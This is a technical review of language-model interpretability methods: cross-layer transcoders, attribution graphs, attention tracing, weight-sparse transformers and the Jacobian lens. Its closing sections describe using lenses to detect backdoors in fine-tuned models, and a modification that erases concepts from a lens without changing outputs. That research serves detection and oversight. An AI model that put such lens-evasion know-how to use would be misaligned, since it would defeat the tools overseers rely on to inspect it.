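1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of MLP layer l is therefore Σ over layers k ≤ l of (activations at layer k) × W_dec(k → l), with a separate decoder for each pair of layers. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features.
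2. Run the original model on one prompt, and freeze its attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run.
3. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT, and add an error node wherever its output differs from the original. The result now reproduces the original run exactly.
4. Compute the edges. The edge from s to t is the activation of s times the total strength of all linear paths from its decoders to the encoder of t, either straight along the stream or through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.
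5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same part on this prompt into "supernodes".
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The exact match after step 3 is no evidence that the CLT is right, since the error nodes guarantee it.

For step 5, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

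B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from a feature and 30% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its own input from a token and half from another error node. The token then has 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the influence on the output, and errors have the other 65%. The replacement score is the share that traces back to tokens. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph scored 0.61, while a graph from ordinary transcoders, trained separately on each layer, scored 0.37. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces what the graph explains by about 20%.

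Cross-layer features also shorten the graphs. When several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, ordinary transcoders produce a chain of nearly identical features, which a CLT can merge into one. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from token to output was 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Its graph has three main routes to the answer. One works out the last digit, and the other two estimate the size of the sum with different precision. With the two size routes drawn as one, the steps are:

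6 and 9 as last digits → "6 + 9" → "sum ends in 5" → "sum ends in 95"

rough sizes of both numbers → pairs of rough sizes → "sum near 92" → "sum ends in 95"

The middle features act like entries in a lookup table, and the model needs something like them for the reason the Google DeepMind team gave about athletes' names. A feature adds up what the two numbers contribute, so a "sum is 5" feature that was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs therefore have to come before the general "sum" features that combine them.

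Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group of features to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit route but left "sum near 92" mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, though the same logic would predict 92, so the match between 98 and 9 + 9 may be partly luck. Reversing the low-precision features for size weakened the estimate of the sum and left the last digit unchanged. The separation between last digit and size is well supported, but the exact wrong answers are hard to predict.

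The features resemble the rules in Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics", with links between them. This doesn't refute Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding of a helix in other models. Transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen in a joint report by several organisations that reproduced the method on open models. Training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its shape. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 36 and 59 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

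### What the graphs miss

Without frozen attention and error nodes, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. Errors remain large in newer work. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B that shares a fixed number of active features among all layers. This CLT left an average of 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and roughly 40% in the hardest middle layers.

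Error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. And a feature can be narrower than its label. Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single "say during" feature was active on all of them.

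The interventions are a fairly coarse check, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Single features would be harder to test. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), removing one CLT feature at a time mostly had no effect in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, because the features are so redundant. For pairs of features, the influence in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. They also found that a change had fairly similar effects in the replacement and original models one layer later, but that these effects diverged over many layers.

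The most serious omission is why an attention head attends where it does. The graph holds attention weights fixed, so it shows only what the head copied. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show the match between the two "Aunts". The 2021 work on induction heads could explain that match.

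### Tracing attention

Four months later Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another, so if both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ over features f at the destination, g at the source of a_f × a_g × (v_f × W_QK × v_gᵀ) + terms for constants and errors

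Here a_f and a_g are the activations, and v_f and v_g are the features' directions. This expansion has the same form as the four-part one from the work on composition, but with many more parts. Kamath and colleagues also recorded how much each head contributed to each edge.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. An earlier group of heads marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". So in this much larger model, induction relies on meaning as well as literal repetition, though the analysis left out the effects of position.

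On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

The method has two drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues placed autoencoder features on the residual stream at every layer instead of using transcoders, so links through the MLP layers are no longer linear. They also explain a head's score for one position at a time, although each attention weight depends on the scores of other positions too. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead look for the few directions in the residual stream through which one token causes a head to attend to it.

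### Features named by the tokens they promote

Attribution graphs still end with direct logit attribution, so they share the strengths and weaknesses of the logit lens. Leaving aside paths through attention and holding the normalisation fixed, the weight of the edge from a feature to the token "basketball" is the feature's activation times the dot product of its summed decoder vectors with that token's column of the unembedding matrix. Researchers also routinely label late-layer features by the tokens they promote, as in "say basketball".

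Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested this on the greater-than task. The company trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, built a graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711, and computed how much each important feature promoted each possible end year. Many features were clearly relevant. But one of the strongest mainly promoted years above 60 whatever the start year was, even though the passages that activated it most strongly suggested that it compared numbers. Another affected the logits only when the war began in 1711, and a third promoted even numbers after odd ones. These features looked less tidy than the neurons Hanna and colleagues had found. Goodfire suggests that scoring each feature on its own may miss how features work together, and that choosing features from a single prompt may have included some that don't matter.

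In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic showed that the tokens a feature promotes can be a misleading label for it. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two similar features were active, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing the first made the model answer "Red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature was about green in colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

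The researchers repeated the test with ten groups of three to five features, where only one feature in each group affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each feature. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding the later features it feeds into instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was still only 0.355, so a feature's effect remains hard to predict from its description.

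### When a transcoder finds a different method

A circuit of attention heads is part of the original model, and a faithfulness score measures whether that part is enough to reproduce the behaviour being studied. A transcoder introduces another risk because it replaces one of the model's calculations with a new one, which may reach the same result in a different way.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple case. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and a transcoder normally learns exactly the same computation. But when one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. The original layer processes this input like any other, so the special feature doesn't correspond to anything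 in the layer. Penalising differences in how the layer's and the transcoder's outputs respond to small changes in the input largely removed the feature.

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a hand-built model of the statement "a differs from b, and c differs from d". Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

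e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1), g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

The model takes two steps. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. It had memorised the four combinations that make the statement true, and its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. In simplified form, the feature for the combination above is

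max(0, a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other 15. Transcoders trained on each layer separately recovered both steps.

The difference matters when someone changes the model. Removing e, f, g and h stops the original from producing the answer, but the CLT's circuit implies that removing them would not change the answer. The two can also give different outputs on new inputs. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original gives 1, while the four simplified features add up to 0.

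The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because using an already active early feature to write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there. The usual penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoders. Four decoders of length 1 form a vector of length √4 = 2, so the penalty for writing to four layers is at most twice the penalty for writing to one.

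The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, a CLT used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders used similar numbers across layers. The pattern was weaker in Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B. That CLT used the most features in the middle layers, where the MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct, but it also used more in the early layers than reconstruction difficulty would explain, and fewer than one per token in the last layer.

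The two kinds of transcoder can also give conflicting explanations. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Separate transcoders found features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and these features had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph ran almost directly from the input tokens to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation.

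Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the separate transcoders could be wrong instead of the CLT, although the verb features' effect on the invented licence counts in their favour. This CLT may also just have happened to miss a feature, and one example can't establish how often that happens. Some researchers also think a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. In the toy model it does, but only for values outside the training data. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned of the problem, after a CLT graph left out a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other.

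Applying the sparsity penalty to each decoder separately would stop it from favouring features that write to many layers, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 this made little difference to how features were spread across layers. Limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write might help more. For now, it is safer to compare a CLT graph with one from separate transcoders and, where they disagree about an intermediate step, to test that step by removing it from the original model.

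### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers can avoid a substitute by using the model's own neurons as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did clearly worse than either kind of transcoder on their measures, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits built from neurons are already sparse. Researchers can also train a model from the start to have neurons that are easier to understand.

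In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues described such models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained the models at OpenAI on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to just a few entries of the residual stream.

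The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and searched for the smallest circuit that did each one well when the activity of every other part of the model was replaced with its average. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

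One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model outputs.

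A circuit for closing bracketed lists led to a less obvious prediction. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model uses the average to judge how deeply a list is nested. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better support than Wang and colleagues got from adding a second Mary, because few people would have thought to test long lists without knowing the circuit.

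These circuits are part of the model itself, so they need no error nodes and no replacement model that might use a different method. But the tasks are simple, and Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked easy. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team has had trouble scaling them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The team doesn't expect to train frontier models this way.

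To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the existing model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. However, the sparse model is again a substitute for the model being explained, and it could match that model's activations while computing them differently.

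## 2026: reading intermediate steps with the Jacobian lens

Transcoders and sparse models explain a language model through a second, separately trained network. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the simpler idea behind the logit lens, which is to read the model's own residual stream as words. They introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it mainly to find intermediate steps, meaning concepts that a model works out on the way to an answer but that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

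### An average derivative

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens takes account of what the later layers do to the stream. Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the stream at layer l and position t. The later layers carry the change forward, so the numbers in the final stream shift a little too, at position t and, through attention, at later positions. The ratios of these shifts to the original change make up a square matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. The lens uses its average:

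J_l = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Jacobian lens at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, J_l h_l equals h_l, and the second formula is the logit lens. The Jacobian for a single prompt combines a concept's general effect on what the model says with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps mostly the general effect.

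Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian across 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, but ten prompts were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses on their tests. Each prompt takes one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream. Once the average is computed, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. They usually measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that Gurnee and colleagues' code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical.

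Counting later positions matters a lot. After "Michael Jordan", a model is unlikely to produce "basketball" as the next word, but it may well produce it later. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that versions of the lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

### Why the lens is less likely to skip ahead

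Because training fits the tuned lens to the model's final output, it can show "Paris" where the stream so far holds only "France". An average derivative is less prone to this, as a small example shows. Let f be 1 when the stream holds "France" and c be 1 when the text asks for a capital, and let both be 0 otherwise. A later neuron adds this much to "Paris":

p = 2 × max(0, f + c − 1.5)

So p is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose "France" is present at 1% of positions, and the text calls for a capital at 10% of positions, whether or not "France" is present. Both are then present at one position in 1,000. A tiny change in f affects p only at those positions, where the derivative is 2, so the average derivative is 0.002. A straight-line fit instead measures how much higher p is on average when "France" is present. That difference is 0.1, fifty times the average derivative.

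The example works only because "France" is usually absent. If activations followed a normal distribution and nothing else affected the output, the average derivative would equal the fitted slope, by a result called Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a version of this result to relate the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how non-normal activations and nonlinear layers make the two differ. The Jacobian lens's advantage over a fitted lens therefore depends on how the model's activations are distributed.

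On a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after the intermediate step "Mars", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.) The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of its added constant, which is the same for every input.

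Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens found these steps most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens came last, but it was the best at predicting the model's next token. The Jacobian lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful because it finds much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in later layers.

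*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Finding "spider" in the stream doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped concepts while the model was running. For each token w, the lens has a direction at layer l, v_w = J_lᵀ u_w, where u_w is the list of numbers that W_U holds for that token (its row in the formula above, written as a column). To swap "spider" and "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and computed

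c = V⁺ h

h_patched = h + V (σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the two directions that best reproduce h, and σ swaps those amounts. For example, in two dimensions, suppose v_spider is (1, 0), v_ant is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (3.3, 0.4). Then c is (3, 0.5), because 3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 0.4). A plain dot product of h with v_ant would give 2.3 for "ant" instead of 0.5, because the two directions overlap. After the swap, the stream is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 2.4). In a real stream, the swap leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged.

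Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position, the answer changed to "6". They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement was the model's top answer on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

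Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the two answers directly, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". If the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some "8" and the one for "ant" some "6", it should take effect at the same depth as the direct swap.

In a second check, Gurnee and colleagues started from directions found without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, then split each average into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically made up only 10 to 15% of the variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they held the concept's lens directions at their normal values,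 swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

The model can also use the same direction in several calculations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Over a wider set of questions, 76 of 192 swaps worked, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, so a failed swap may only mean that the model represents the concept in some other way.

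### Arithmetic one step at a time

The lens worked better when the intermediate results were numbers. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the last position, the results reached the top of the lens's ranking in the order the calculation requires: 21 around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Activation patching without the lens gave the same order. To replace an intermediate result, the researchers took the average activation for prompts with a different value, subtracted the average for prompts with the true value, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer as expected around layer 71, replacing 42 around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers.

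They also built an attribution graph for this sum in Sonnet 4.5, using lens directions as the nodes instead of transcoder features. One node, "doubled", fed into 42. Swapping it for "tripled" made the model answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. Since 63 had a different effect at each step, later layers must calculate with it and not just repeat it.

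But the graph didn't show how the model adds 4 and 17. The sum appeared in it already computed, and swapping either number had almost no effect. The graph's lens directions also missed the parts of the stream that carried most of the influence on the answer. Attribution graphs made from learned features are much more complete.

### Components that amplify and relay these directions

To see how MLP layers respond to lens directions, Gurnee and colleagues put one direction at a time through the next layer and measured the size of its output:

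gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(r)‖ over random directions r

In the middle layers, the gain of lens directions rose to about 10, while the gain of directions that single neurons in the preceding layer write stayed near 1. This measure is rough, because a real stream never contains one direction alone. The comparison also favours the lens, because directions that later layers amplify contribute more to the average derivative. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite support for this concern from Ostrow and colleagues, who found that the lens preferentially picks out directions whose effects grow from layer to layer.

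Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads whose OV matrices strengthen lens directions and keep them recognisable, so that "spider" at one position is still "spider" when copied to another. They set the outputs of the top 1% of these heads to zero and checked how many of the lens's 25 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top 25. At the most affected layers, 67% stayed, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. Removing the selected heads changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

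These heads matter more when the model has to report a concept from earlier in the text. In one test, the researchers added a concept's direction to the user's message and asked the model what they had inserted. Removing the relaying heads lowered the success rate from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not lower it. These results describe the heads as a group and don't show which head moved "spider" in the question about legs, or what made it attend to the right place.

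The lens can sometimes help explain a single component when applied to its weights. The encoder of one transcoder feature decoded to "water" in several languages and to common French words, and its decoder to "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The feature apparently turns the idea of water into the start of the French word. One attention head's query matrix decoded to British spellings such as "colour", and its value and output matrices to words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". On real text, this head attended from British spellings to nearby names of Commonwealth countries.

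### What the lens misses

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it shows longer words only in pieces, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". They averaged the stream just before a chosen word was due to appear, and compared it with the averages for other words. This lens showed "photosynthesis" as a whole word. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" also changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the model's final answer instead of an intermediate step. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses the problem of words that span several tokens.

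In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens mostly shows noise. These layers may hold no content that the model could put into words, or the average derivative may be too crude to detect such content across so many later layers. Even in the middle layers, the lens directions active at any one time, typically about 25, account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

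Some calculations don't use these directions. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the line's length, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. The same swap changed that answer to 65.

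A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. The lens showed "Spanish" both when the model continued a Spanish passage and when it named a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

### Replications and later versions

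The invited reviewer found the main claims convincing and reported replicating the core ones on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens computed from only 25 prompts. Intermediate concepts appeared in translation tasks and in prompts with typos, and swaps worked on the translation tasks. But the poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

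In two-step factual recall, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy. Qwen might represent Paris as a general "Frenchness" plus "capital city" and combine the two without first working out "France". This replication supports the claim that the lens reveals useful concepts in other models, but the best evidence that it reveals successive steps still comes from Claude.

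*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* also distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding the algorithms that compute them. The Jacobian lens mainly finds variables. For instance, it can show that 21 comes before 42, but explaining how the model gets 21 from 4 and 17 requires studying the heads and MLP layers involved.

In a test on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the model's predicted next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens worse at predicting the next token. But in this test the Jacobian lens was worse even on tokens further ahead, where its use of later positions should have helped. The test leaves open whether the Jacobian lens can find intermediate concepts in small models, because it didn't look for them and the logit lens works unusually well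 on GPT-2.

Other researchers have since changed the lens or applied it elsewhere. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) adapts it to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of through attention. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices using weights chosen to reveal known intermediate steps on labelled tasks. This brings back some training, but with only eight weights per layer, the lens has little room to learn to compute the answers itself. The J++-lens also changes the backward pass to reduce noise.

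Petrowitsch and colleagues used both versions to look for backdoors in fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. They decoded the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 settings, but it rarely improved the word's combined rank, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

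Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, found a more basic weakness. Real activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones, but the lens's derivative also depends on how the network would respond just outside that part. They proved that, under mild conditions, it is possible to change those responses and the lens's readings without changing the model's outputs on real text. They also trained a small modification that erased concepts from the lens without changing the outputs. Restricting the derivative to directions that real activations take would prevent this, but the restricted lenses they tested did substantially worse.
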